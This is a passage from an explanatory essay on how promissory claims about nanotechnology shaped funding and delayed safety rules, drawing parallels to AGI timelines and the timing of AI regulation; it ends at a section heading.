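# Nanotechnology's Promises, AI Timelines and the Timing of AI Safety Regulation

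## What is a promissory claim, and why is regulation hard to time?

Nanotechnology is the making and use of materials and devices with structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). In the early 2000s, scientists, officials and investors made large promises about it, and governments funded it partly because of those promises. Binding safety rules followed years later and mostly covered more modest technology than had been promised. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises a similar question of timing. The companies that build the most capable AI systems give dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people at most cognitive work, and some of them ask governments to regulate before those dates. A government that takes this request seriously has to decide how much weight to give such promises as evidence.

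"Nanotechnology" and "AI" each cover a near version and a far one. Near nanotechnology consists of engineered nanomaterials: very fine particles, tubes and coatings that change how an ordinary product behaves. Far nanotechnology is the molecular assembler, a proposed machine that would build objects by positioning individual molecules. In the 2000s people used "nanotechnology" for both, and also for a forecast trillion-dollar market. *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (2007), a study of the rhetoric around the field, suggests that a definition based on size had little appeal, so promoters added dreams of what the technology might become. In later years they had to bring the word's meaning back towards the present so that the field could begin to deliver something.

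The near version of AGI is a system that does most desk work about as well as a competent employee. The far version outperforms people in every field and transforms science and the economy. Companies define AGI at different points along this range, so a predicted date for AGI means little unless the speaker says what the system will be able to do.

### What makes a claim promissory

A promissory claim is a statement about what a technology will do, made to win money, permission or attention before the evidence exists. It can turn out to be true. The term is more neutral than "hype", which is a judgment that promissory claims ran well ahead of the evidence available at the time.

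A speech from December 2004 is a very clear example of a promissory claim. The US Under Secretary of Commerce for Technology told a conference held by the insurer Swiss Re that nanotechnology might clean up pollution, feed the hungry, let the blind see and lengthen life, and that any attempt to halt it would therefore be unethical. *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, an essay that reprints the passage, argues that such a promise needs a problem for the technology to solve and a credible speaker. The more urgent and widely acknowledged the problem, the better, and the speaker's credibility depends on past work and connections. Most speakers also give a reason to hurry. The Under Secretary appealed to moral duty, while speakers in Europe have often appealed to the fear of falling behind in a global race.

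A promissory claim differs from a scientific finding, a forecast and a plan. A scientific finding reports completed work that other researchers can check, whereas a broad promise about the future gives them very little to check. Forecasters try to be right and lose standing when they are wrong, but a promissory claim serves its purpose once it secures money or permission, whatever happens afterwards. "AGI within five years" is a forecast when someone bets on it and a promissory claim when someone presents it to investors. A plan commits the speaker's own staff and budget to steps that outsiders can track, while a promise mostly asks for other people's resources.

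Most people who make promissory claims believe them, so the claims are not lies. For *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) interviewed people involved in xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissue in human patients. In the early 1990s the field had expected quick success, and one leading British company foresaw clinical trials in 1996. A decade later, the interviewees thought that optimism had been naive. One prominent researcher could not understand why colleagues had talked as if everyone would get a pig's heart at fifty. A kidney surgeon admitted that many in the field had not realised how long it would take. Brown and Michael argue that scientists who also raise money are cautious about their results as researchers and certain of their promise as fundraisers, and can switch between the two roles without feeling any contradiction.

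Sincerity is therefore a poor test for regulators to use. A company's leaders may fully believe their claim that a technology will arrive by a certain date and still be making it because it brings in capital.

### How a promise changes what happens

Since around 2000, the sociology of expectations, a branch of the social study of science, has examined how promises affect the technologies they describe. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) defines expectations as "real time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". "Real time" means that these representations exist in the present. Brown and Michael recommend looking *at* the future instead of *into* it, which means setting aside for a moment whether a prediction is right and asking what people are doing with it today.

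In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) describes how promises about a technology become requirements. Van Lente and Arie Rip later called this a promise-requirement cycle. Someone announces that a technology could do a certain thing. Funders and allies find this attractive and put it on a shared agenda, which gives researchers money and some protection from demands for quick returns. The researchers who accept the money then have to deliver. The possibility has become a specification, and rivals and suppliers who want to stay in the field must work to it too. Partial results then support the next promise, which is usually more specific.

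Moore's law is the standard example of a promissory claim. It began as an observation about the number of components on a chip and became an expectation that computing power would keep rising while its cost fell. *The Future as Practice* (Alvial-Palavicino, 2015) recounts how an association of chip companies and researchers issued yearly forecasts of where the trend should go next and organised the industry's work around them. A company that assumed its competitors would reach the next step on time had little choice but to aim for it too. Moore's law held for so long partly because the industry treated it as a deadline.

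Moore's law is also an extreme case and a poor basis for generalising, because it depended on an unusually well-coordinated network of firms and other industries relied on the result. Alvial-Palavicino notes that most expectations do not materialise, though even those that fail shape their field. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars who have worked on the subject since 2002, states more bluntly in *About the network* that as fields mature, early hype often proves vastly disproportionate to what comes of it.

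Even a promise that fails can close off alternatives. The essay on techno-scientific promises describes how several options narrow to one promise, which turns into requirements and then seems necessary. Options that get no early support die out. The essay's example is agricultural research, where investment in genetically modified plants locked out ecological farming methods that might have brought wide benefits. Nobody can show afterwards that the chosen path was the best, because nobody developed the others far enough to compare.

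A very general promise, which this literature calls an umbrella promise, covers many narrower ones and does well in policy debate because it excludes nobody. It can also stall investment. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* uses two branches of nanotechnology to argue that companies hesitate to put money into concrete products when nobody has specified what the eventual demand will be.

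Promises can also shape regulatory bodies before there is any product to regulate. One of Brown and Michael's interviewees, a government regulator, recalled that whole-organ transplants from animals had seemed imminent, so the oversight committee included a transplant surgeon but no neurologists or neurosurgeons. By the time of the interviews, hopes for whole organs had faded, but the committee's membership still reflected them, even though some uses of animal cells would have involved the brain.

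Promoters also tend to tell investors and patent offices that a technology is radically new, but when worries about safety come up, they call it a small step from what people have always done. The essay gives genetic modification and nanotechnology as examples, and observes that distrust follows when people encounter both accounts. Klaessig (2021), in *Traversing Technology Trajectories*, finds that the claims promoters use to attract investment may later create unforeseen hurdles to acceptance. Nanotechnology's promoters claimed that matter shows unique phenomena at very small scales, and this claim challenged ordinary regulatory practice. If a material truly behaves like nothing before it, regulators have a reason to doubt that the old safety tests still apply.

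### Who believes the promise, and who pays for it

How certain people are about a technology's promise may depend on how close they are to the research, which makes it harder for officials to know whose judgment to trust. Brown and Michael describe this pattern using the "certainty trough", an idea from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. Those who produce the knowledge are fairly uncertain about it because they see every failed run. Outsiders and competitors are uncertain for other reasons. People who use the knowledge without producing it are the least uncertain, and an official who relies on a laboratory's published account seems to belong to this last group. The evidence is a small set of interviews about one medical field, so it supports a suspicion more than a rule, and the trough narrows as disappointments accumulate. Still, it suggests that officials should ask bench scientists as well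 as the chief executive.

The gains and losses from a promise also fall on different people. Brown and Michael point out that entrepreneurs profit from a quick rise in share value and have no obligation to fulfil the longer-term promise. If it fails, investors, patients and public policy usually bear the burden while the entrepreneurs move on to the next speculative field, so there is little to discourage exaggeration.

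How strongly a technology is promoted partly reflects competition for funds, and is weak evidence of whether the technology will work. Many people nevertheless treat loud promises as false ones, assuming that every technology passes from inflated hope through disappointment to modest usefulness. Brown and Michael object that this account is circular, because people who use it treat high expectations as a sign that a technology is young, and then explain the high expectations by its youth.

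Past failures do not settle the question either, because people draw different lessons from them. When Brown and Michael asked whether stem cells would repeat the history of xenotransplantation, a biotechnology researcher said they would face the same obstacles. A kidney surgeon expected fewer, because putting a pig's kidney into a person goes against basic biology and growing human cells does not. Both used a past disappointment to argue about a new field, and each statement could help or hurt that field. Anyone who cites nanotechnology in an argument about AI is doing the same and should explain why the two cases are alike.

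### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a regulator who could discount every promise perfectly would find timing hard, for a reason that the British scholar David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can steer it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

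The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives two reasons why regulation is hard to time. First, a young technology is still changing, and many of its effects appear only after companies have sold products based on it widely and people have had time to adjust their behaviour. Second, over the same period, more owners, workers and customers come to want the technology to continue, so opposition to any rule grows along with the knowledge needed to write a good one.

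If taken literally, the dilemma would make good regulation impossible, but the article rejects that reading based on the historical record. It separates two conditions that Collingridge tied to timing: knowing enough about a risk, and having the legal, political and practical means to control it. These do not always move in opposite directions. A new factory process may emit an old pollutant whose danger regulators already understand. In nuclear power and civil aviation, knowledge of rare disasters was poor but control was strong, because competent organisations ran the systems, designers could add many layers of safety, and hardly anyone opposed strict control in principle. In the early 1970s, biologists paused the first experiments in recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes between organisms, while experts assessed the danger, and resumed under tighter laboratory rules. The article concedes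 that when so little is known, a good outcome may have been luck.

Its list of hard cases includes both AI and nanotechnology as weakly defined technologies, meaning that each name covers a changing collection of methods and uses. People attach extravagant hopes and fears to the name, and a rule written for the name will probably restrict harmless activities and miss dangerous ones. Regulators therefore face the same problem with near and far versions of a technology.

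Collingridge proposed ways to manage the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite it constantly and rarely engage with his remedies. These include keeping several technical options alive, choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes, and managing entrenchment so that decisions can still be corrected. For instance, a system of many small units is easier to change than a few huge plants that depend on specialised infrastructure. The remedies are practical because a government can pursue them before it knows which promise will come true.

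### Two ways to get the timing wrong

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to shape, calls a current form of the problem an "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks comes slowly. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

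When regulators also have to judge promises, they can make two distinct errors. The first is to act on a promise that fails. The regulator writes rules for a technology that never arrives, or arrives in another form, and is left with institutions built for the wrong thing, such as the xenotransplantation committee. Early rules can also be too rigid to cover the technology that does arrive. The law review article mentions legislative attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research, which drew clumsy boundaries that scientists easily got around as their methods advanced.

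The second error is to wait for proof before regulating a technology whose promise comes true. Countries did this with cars, putting millions of dirty vehicles on the road before they began to clean them up. That went tolerably well because the damage built up gradually and engineers found affordable controls while the argument continued. The article notes that catching up later counts as success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. Where the harm could be sudden or permanent, this error is much more serious, and it is little reassurance that earlier technologies allowed time to catch up.

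A regulator can make both errors at once. In the 2000s, much of the public debate on nanotechnology was about "grey goo", a scenario in which self-copying machines consume everything around them, though this was only loosely related to laboratory work at the time. Officials who considered only whether this distant scenario would happen could correctly conclude that it would not, and still be late in testing the nanoparticles already on sale.

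## What did nanotechnology promise, and what arrived?

The grey goo scenario grew out of nanotechnology's first large promise. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a molecular assembler no more than a few hundred atoms across, with a computer and a robotic arm. It could copy itself, so engineers would need to make only one, and its copies could make everything else. Drexler expected very cheap manufacturing and machines that repair living cells, but warned that self-copying machines could get out of control. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) gave calculations meant to show that such machinery could work, but nobody had built it.

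### What five experts expected in 1995

In 1995 *Wired* magazine asked five experts when the first assembler would exist and when the first nanotechnology law would appear.

| Expert | First assembler | First law | Law compared with assembler |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2005 | 1998 | 7 years earlier |
| B | 2025 | 2036 | 11 years later |
| C | 2015 | 2015 | same year |
| D | 2010 | 1995 | 15 years earlier |
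| E | 2000 | 2000 | same year |
| Mean | 2011 | 2009 | 2 years earlier |

None of the five experts expected a law shortly before the machine, although the means alone give that impression. Their dates for the law span 41 years, from the year of the poll to 2036, and the 2036 answer raises the mean by about seven years (the other four average 2002). An official who saw only the mean would have planned for a law in 14 years, without learning that the experts disagreed about whether it was due immediately or a generation later.

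All five predicted dates for an assembler have passed without one being built. The predicted dates for a law are harder to judge, because "law" could mean several things. A US nanotechnology act became law in December 2003, but its purpose was to organise and fund research. In 2009 the European Union adopted cosmetics rules with specific duties for nanomaterials. That year matches the mean of the five experts' answers, but only by luck, because the answers were scattered and none was within five years of 2009.

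In 1997, Pescovitz reported in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* that practical applications of nanotechnology were still scarce. He knew how much people expected of the field because he had co-written *Reality Check* (1996), a book of expert forecasts.

### How the promise became a market

The next big promise came from the US government. In March 1999 Mihail Roco, an official at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, proposed to the White House a national programme with a budget of about half a billion dollars a year. President Clinton announced it in January 2000 as the National Nanotechnology Initiative. He asked his audience to imagine materials ten times as strong as steel, the contents of the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube, and tests that find a tumour when it is only a few cells in size. None of these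 goals required an assembler, but he admitted that some might take 20 years or more.

Other countries followed quickly. *Broader societal issues of nanotechnology* (Roco, 2003) estimated that governments worldwide had raised annual spending on nanotechnology research from $432 million in 1997 to almost $3 billion in 2003, and that at least 35 countries had started national activities.

The figure that people remembered came from an NSF workshop in September 2000. Roco reported the workshop's estimate that products in which nanotechnology would "play a key role" would have a worldwide impact of more than $1 trillion a year by 2015 and require about 2 million workers. The organisers based the estimate on a review of industrial research in the United States, Japan and Western Europe.

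The jobs figures were calculated from the $1 trillion figure for products, so they aren't independent evidence and would be wrong if that figure was wrong. *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development*, an early account of the programme, divides $1 trillion of products by an assumed $500,000 of output per worker to get 2 million workers. Roco then assumed that each of these jobs would create another 2.5, as he believed had happened in information technology, which brought the total to 7 million.

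The wording of the promise also varied. In *International Strategy*, the trillion dollars covers products "affected by" nanotechnology, a much weaker condition than nanotechnology playing a key role in them. Most people who repeated the number dropped both qualifications and called it the nanotechnology market. The nanotechnology news site Nanowerk complains in *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* that the number turned up everywhere in articles, business plans and funding applications. It also quotes a white paper by the consultancy Cientifica that gives the NSF's jobs forecast as 200 million workers, a hundred times the original.

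### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

While the market forecast spread, Richard Smalley, a leading scientific spokesman for the American initiative, argued that Drexler's assemblers were physically impossible. Smalley was a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule. He and Drexler debated this in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. The introduction to their exchange, reproduced in *Drexler Smalley Debate*, names two objections that Smalley had published in *Scientific American* in September 2001.

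Smalley called the first objection the "fat fingers problem". When a chemical bond forms, the atoms around it shift as well, so a machine would have to hold many atoms at once to control the reaction fully, each with its own finger. But the fingers are made of atoms too, so they cannot be much smaller than the things they hold, and a space about a nanometre wide has no room for them all. His "sticky fingers problem" was that an atom reactive enough to be useful would often bond to the finger that carried it, and the machine could not release it in the right place.

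Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers. The machine would hold a reactive molecule by a larger structure that serves as a handle, and press it against the workpiece at a chosen spot. The reactive fragment would then bond to the workpiece through ordinary chemistry, as long as the designer had picked a reaction in which it binds more strongly to the workpiece than to the tool. Drexler pointed to the ribosome, the molecular machine in every living cell that builds proteins by joining amino acids in a set order, without fingers that grip single atoms.

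Smalley answered that the example had limits, because enzymes and ribosomes work in water and make the materials of living things, not steel or silicon chips. An assembler that used their kind of chemistry would have the same limits, he argued, and Drexler had yet to say what other kind it could use. Drexler replied that he was proposing mechanical systems that would need neither water nor enzymes. The exchange ended without agreement.

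Smalley's finger objections are strong against a machine that picks up loose atoms but weak against one that uses handles. The ribosome proves that a molecular machine can assemble one family of products from a fixed set of parts, but not that a machine could make almost anything, which was the claim that made assemblers exciting and frightening. A working tool that reliably performed even a few of the proposed reactions would have advanced the debate more than another round of letters.

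Smalley also believed that speculation about the dangers of self-copying machines threatened public support for nanotechnology. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had published a widely read essay on those dangers in *Wired* in April 2000. The Foresight Nanotech Institute, which promotes Drexler's ideas, attributes Smalley's attack to fear for government funding. These concerns may explain why he spoke up when he did, but they have no bearing on whether his chemistry was right.

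By then the funders had narrowed the field. The initiative defined nanotechnology by its scale and the properties that matter shows at that scale, which covers even a powder or a coating. The nine priority areas it listed in its first five years included nanostructured materials, electronics, medical diagnosis and energy, but not an assembler. Keiper (2003) observed in *The Nanotechnology Revolution* that what nanotechnology would mean for the future depended on which definition was realized. By then, public money overwhelmingly went to work under the more modest definition.

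Officials had dropped the assembler from their programme but still gave a date for something that sounded related to it. Roco described four generations of products: passive structures such as coatings from 2001, active ones such as targeted drugs from about 2005, three-dimensional systems around 2010, and molecular systems around 2015. Research for the last generation was to include the design of molecular machines.

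### What the National Academies could judge

The 2003 act called for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" could manufacture materials and devices, a narrower question than the one Drexler had raised. In self-assembly, molecules drift together and settle into a stable pattern without a machine to place them, as water molecules do when they form ice. The US National Academies examined the question in their 2006 review of the initiative, and the committee chose to consider more ambitious manufacturing systems too.

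The National Research Council committee gave a clear answer on self-assembly. *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), the relevant chapter of its review, concludes that self-assembly works for materials and moderately complex devices, and that manufacturers already used it. But self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, so the chance of a fatal error rises with the number of parts. If each joining step failed once in a million attempts, an object with a million parts would come out perfect about 37 per cent of the time, and one with ten million parts about once in 22,000 attempts. Cells and factories avoid this problem by sorting, purifying and checking components along the way, which goes beyond simple self-assembly.

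The committee could not reach a verdict on Drexler's proposals. It found that his arguments used accepted science, but that hardly anyone had demonstrated the key ideas in a laboratory. To make large objects, the machinery would need a very low error rate, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency, and the committee wrote that the levels engineers might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". A computer model can show that a structure would be stable if it existed, but not how to build it, and the committee did not regard the existing arguments as a research plan. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket, a fairly favorable comparison, since rockets did reach space half a century later.

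Researchers had made some relevant progress in the laboratory, using scanning probes, instruments with an extremely sharp tip, to move single atoms on a surface. In 2004 a group connected with an Australian quantum computing project placed individual phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. These experiments were slow and very difficult, and the committee saw a vast gap between them and high-volume production. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. This encouraged supporters of assemblers, as the title of Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* shows, though sceptics could find equal support in the same report.

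The committee also judged that it was too early to measure nanotechnology's effect on the economy. In *Economic Impact* (2006), another chapter of the National Research Council's review, it called the available data "unreliable, inconsistent, or non-existent" and noted that the path from discovery to product often takes 20 years or more. The best figures it could find came from the consultancy Lux Research, which put sales of nanotechnology products at $158 billion in 2004. But 92 per cent of this came from materials and processes that industry had used for decades, such as high-strength alloys. Start-up companies in the field employed about 6,250 people worldwide. Lux also forecast $2.6 trillion in product revenue for 2014, but the committee said it could not verify the basis for the firm's estimates.

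Six years into a national programme, an expert panel with access to officials and companies could not confirm nanotechnology's far-off promise or its economic one, but it could say a good deal about what already existed.

### Did the trillion dollars arrive?

In February 2014 the NSF announced that the forecast had come true two years early. Its notice, reprinted in Lab Manager as *Market report on emerging nanotechnology now available*, cited a Lux survey which found that worldwide revenue from nano-enabled products had grown from $339 billion in 2010 to $731 billion in 2012 and more than $1 trillion in 2013.

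For that same year, BCC Research's *Nanotechnology* (2014) put the global market at $22.9 billion, about one forty-fourth as much. The firm's earlier edition, *Nanotechnology* (2010), had forecast a little over $26 billion for 2015, the year the market was supposed to reach $1 trillion. ACerS Bulletin's *Nanotechnology market expected to reach $90.5B by 2021*, which uses a similarly narrow definition, gives $34.3 billion for 2015. Counted this way, the market fell more than 96 per cent short of the promised $1 trillion.

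Most of the gap comes from what each firm counted. Lux added up the full price of finished products that contained nanotechnology. BCC counted the nanomaterials, the simple devices and the tools for making them. For medicines, it counted only what the particle maker received. It left out carbon black in tyres, photographic silver and activated carbon because industry had used them for decades and their volume would have dominated the total. It also left out nanoscale computer chips, though they were new, because they too would have dominated the total.

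Lux knew how much its forecast depended on what it counted. Assembly's *Nanotech Frontiers* reported that Lux forecast $2.6 trillion of products for 2014 but only $13 billion of basic nanomaterials. The first figure is 200 times the second. Similarly, Jusko (2007) reports in *Nano Growth* that Cientifica expected a 2015 market of $1.5 trillion without semiconductors and electronics and $2.95 trillion with them. In a forecast that counts whole products, ten cents' worth of nanomaterial in a $100 dose of a drug would add the full $100 to the total.

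Nanowerk objected that this method could make any ingredient look like a giant industry. The American market for colour pigments was worth $2 billion to $3 billion a year. If pigment makers shrank their particles to the nanoscale, analysts could add in the value of every painted, printed and dyed product and report a market worth hundreds of billions, although only the particle size had changed.

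In IEEE Spectrum's *Sales Figures for Nanomaterials Constitute Just One Economic Metric of Nanotechnology*, a blogger defended the large market figures by arguing that if a drug cannot work without its nanoparticle, the drug's whole value depends on the particle, however cheap it is. The blogger accepted that this reasoning fails for a car with nanoparticles in its paint, since the car would exist anyway. The argument is reasonable as a point about importance, but it is a poor way to add up a market, because most products have several parts they cannot do without. If each part receives credit for the full price, the total comes to several times what customers paid.

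Whether the forecast came true depends on how it is read. If it meant $1 trillion of products "affected by" nanotechnology, it did. If nanotechnology had to play a key role in those products, Lux's count does not show that it did. According to Nanowerk, Lux counted the full price of a Chevrolet Impala because one component contained nanoparticles. As a forecast about nanotechnology sold as such, it failed badly. The original estimate also placed about $800 billion of the trillion in the United States, but the Lux survey found American revenue of only $318 billion in 2013, a shortfall the NSF's notice did not mention. The NSF and the initiative's coordinating office had paid for part of the survey, so the people who made the forecast helped fund its assessment.

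BCC's cautious definition gave smaller figures that were easier to check, but its forecasts could still be wrong. In 2004 it predicted a market of $28.7 billion for 2008, but it later put the 2009 market at $11.7 billion. Its 2010 forecast was too low, because by its own count the market had already reached about $26 billion in 2014. Lux did worse with its broad measure, expecting roughly $1.5 trillion for 2010 and later counting $339 billion.

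### What arrived under other names

In the narrow count, nanomaterials made up $9 billion of the $11.7 billion that BCC recorded for 2009, and nanodevices only $31 million. Nothing on the market resembled the gears and arms of the assembler. Several important technologies did arrive, but most of their users would not call them nanotechnology.

Quantum dots are semiconductor crystals a few nanometres across whose colour depends on their size. They now improve the colours of television screens, and in 2023 three scientists won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering and developing them. The business was still small in 2013, when BCC estimated worldwide sales at $121 million. The NSF had predicted a trillion-dollar nanotechnology market by that year.

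Lipid nanoparticles are tiny droplets of fat that protect a fragile drug and carry it into cells. The Covid-19 vaccines from Pfizer and BioNTech and from Moderna used them to deliver messenger RNA, which carries the instructions for making a viral protein. These vaccines come closer than any other product in this history to the medical benefits that promoters had in mind in 2000, and they would not have worked without the particles. They also show a problem with the test of necessity, because they depended just as much on the messenger RNA, so their entire value could be credited to biotechnology too.

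Computer chips are the largest case, but it is hard to credit the promises of 2000 with them. The National Research Council noted that by 2006 the newest factories were making circuits with wires 90 nanometres wide, and some features were smaller still. These circuits are nanotechnology by the initiative's own definition, but chip makers had been shrinking components for decades before the initiative existed, on a schedule the industry set for itself. The committee calculated that if the smallest dimension continued to halve every five years, factories would work at the scale of single atoms in about 40 years, but that silicon transistors would stop functioning before then.

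These products reached the public as screens, medicines and electronics, through industries that already had regulators. None of them needed a new kind of factory or a self-copying machine. Roco had expected this in 2003, when he wrote that each industry already had rules for handling chemicals and biological materials, and that the task was to find out what difference the nanoscale structure made.

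## Why did nanotechnology's rules take so long?

Governments took most of the two decades after Roco's 2003 article to add rules specific to nanomaterials.

| Date | Event | Legal force | Time after July 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Rice University scientists tell the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that engineered nanomaterials might accumulate in the body | Warning | |
| January 2003 | The ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, calls for a moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials | Warning | |
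| December 2003 | The US nanotechnology act organises and funds research | No safety duties for companies | |
| July 2004 | The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering advise caution about nanoparticles | Official warning | 0 |
| September 2006 | The UK opens a reporting scheme | Voluntary | 2 years 2 months |
| January 2008 | The EPA opens a reporting scheme | Voluntary | 3 years 6 months |
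| October 2011 | The European Commission recommends a common definition | Advisory | 7 years 3 months |
| January 2013 | France starts a compulsory register | Binding | 8 years 5 months |
| July 2013 | EU cosmetics rules, adopted in November 2009, take effect | Binding | 9 years |
| August 2017 | The EPA's reporting rule takes effect | Binding | 13 years |
| January 2020 | Nanomaterial requirements take effect under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law | Binding | 15 years 5 months |

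Governance lag is the time between the first official recognition of a risk and a binding rule in force. The table measures it from a government-commissioned study in which Britain's leading academies advised caution because scientists knew so little about how nanoparticles affect health and the environment. The lags range from about eight and a half years to fifteen and a half, but they change somewhat with the starting point. The EPA's lag is just over 12 years if measured from its own first public meeting on the subject, in June 2005, and more than 15 from the Rice scientists' warning.

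Most of the eventual rules were fairly mild. The EPA's rule makes companies report once, using information they already have or can reasonably obtain, and requires no new tests. France requires a yearly declaration from anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams of a substance in nanoparticle form. Under the cosmetics rules, manufacturers must print "(nano)" after the ingredient's name and, for many such products, notify the European Commission six months before sale. Only the REACH amendments require safety data across the chemical industry. A compulsory register also doesn't have to take long to set up. France passed the law behind its register in July 2010, and companies had to report from 2013.

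### Two schemes that relied on volunteers

Britain was the first of the two to ask companies for information. Defra (2006), the UK environment department, admitted that it had very little evidence about the risks of engineered nanomaterials, which made it hard to tell how far existing controls covered them. In response, the department launched a scheme on 22 September 2006 that invited companies and researchers to share what they knew, according to Nanowerk's *UK launches reporting scheme to address nanotechnology uncertainties* (2006). The Royal Society and its partner academy supported the scheme, provided it did not delay the safety research they had asked for.

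The minister responsible for the UK's voluntary reporting scheme called it critical that as many organisations as possible take part, according to Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*. Few did. The department had six submissions by April 2007 and believed more were on the way (Bergeson 2007, *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). By October there were nine. The department's advisers had by then concluded that better guidance would raise participation (Bergeson 2007, *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance*). The count was still nine in May 2008 (Bergeson 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*), and it reached 11 by the end of that year, nine from industry and two from universities.

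The American scheme was more ambitious and took much longer to design. After the public meeting of June 2005, an official advisory committee proposed a voluntary programme and ways to judge it, including how many companies joined, how much useful information they supplied, and whether their safety practices were adequate. Two scientific consultations, a concept paper and another public meeting followed. The EPA launched its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program on 28 January 2008, 31 months after the first meeting.

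The programme had two parts. In the basic part, companies sent in whatever information they already held, ideally within six months. In the in-depth part, they agreed to sponsor new tests. EPA staff contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and spoke at over 30 meetings. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) records that 16 companies and associations had responded by the six-month target. The total had reached 29 by 8 December 2008, with information on 123 materials, and four companies had joined the in-depth part.

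To estimate what was missing, EPA staff compared the submissions with two public lists: Nanowerk's catalogue of nanomaterials for sale, and an inventory of consumer products kept by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. They concluded that companies had not reported about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials that were probably on sale.

That figure is rough. Nanowerk's catalogue included foreign suppliers and materials sold only for research, and the product inventory relied on manufacturers' own claims. The staff also had to choose a cutoff for counting a chemical in Nanowerk's catalogue as commercial, and they chose five listed versions. The gap looks smaller if one counts chemicals instead of individual materials, but most of the market still went unreported. Companies reported 28 of the 91 chemicals that seemed to be on sale in nanoscale form, and they reported commercial production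 for only 15 of those 28.

The submissions also left out much of the information regulators most needed. Companies described their materials, uses and safety practices, but very few sent studies of how toxic the materials were or what happened to them in the environment.

The EPA still wrote, with some justification, that the programme "can be considered successful". In under a year it had learned things it would not otherwise have known, and it had identified several companies that needed to file legal notices for their carbon nanotubes and other carbon molecules. Submissions covered 12 of the 14 materials in an international testing programme. But the EPA's advisers had proposed judging the programme partly by participation and by the amount and quality of information, and the EPA called for more on both counts in its report. It also conceded that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily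 test their nanoscale materials."

Critics had predicted this. The launch notice, EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008), records that several commenters wanted binding rules instead, while others wanted the agency to prepare such rules while the voluntary programme ran. Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) says that the advisory committee had urged the EPA more than three years earlier to start on mandatory measures at once. The fund's spokesman had sat on that committee and was not neutral, but a comment summarised in the launch notice describes the committee's advice in much the same way.

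The EPA ended the programme in December 2009 and turned to compulsory reporting. *EPA Needs to Manage Nanomaterial Risks More Effectively* (2011), a report by the agency's Office of Inspector General, found that the EPA had legal authority over nanomaterials but lacked the data on exposure and toxicity to use it well. The EPA's proposed rules for industrial chemicals were still waiting for approval from the White House budget office, which had received one of them in October 2010. The inspectors first titled their report "EPA Cannot Effectively Assess or Manage Nanomaterial Risks", but softened the title after the agency objected.

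The EPA published a proposed reporting rule in April 2015 and the final version in January 2017. Designing and running the voluntary programme took only four and a half of the 12 years between the first meeting and the final rule. The other seven and a half came after the agency had given up on voluntary reporting. The programme delayed the rule mainly by coming first. If the EPA had drafted a compulsory rule at the same time, as some of its critics wanted, the long wait for approval could have begun years earlier.

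### Nobody agreed on what to regulate

A voluntary scheme can use a vague definition because nobody breaks the law by misreading it. The EPA took advantage of this in 2008 and set no firm boundary on which materials companies could report. A compulsory rule needs a firm boundary, and regulators had several reasonable ones to choose from. In *Settling into the midstream*, a review of nearly 90 papers on governing nanotechnology, Bosso (2016) asks whether to regulate a material by its composition, the properties it gains at small size, or its purpose.

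American law already defined new chemicals in a way that excluded many nanomaterials. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to notify the EPA before it makes a new chemical, but the EPA identifies chemicals by their molecular structure and ignores particle size. A company that ground an approved compound down to 20 nanometres was therefore still selling an existing chemical and did not have to notify the agency. Carbon nanotubes can count as new because their atoms are arranged differently from those in graphite, but many manufacturers were unsure about this until the EPA clarified it in October 2008. Critics wanted the agency to take physical characteristics into account too, but it kept its approach after considering their comments.

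The European Commission based its 2011 definition on size, but real powders contain particles of many sizes. It therefore recommended calling a material "nano" if at least half of its particles, by number, measured between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. Counting particles instead of weighing them makes a large difference. Suppose a powder consists of equal numbers of round particles 50 and 500 nanometres wide. Each large particle is ten times as wide as a small one and so weighs a thousand times as much. The powder meets the definition because half its particles are nano-sized, even though they make up only about 0.1 per cent of its weight. A manufacturer that has always sold such a powder by the kilogram could have been making a nanomaterial for decades without knowing it.

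This definition didn't replace the one in the cosmetics rules, which covers only materials that are made on purpose and do not dissolve or break down in the body. The same particles could therefore count as a nanomaterial under one European rule but not another.

### Regulators needed evidence before they could ask for it

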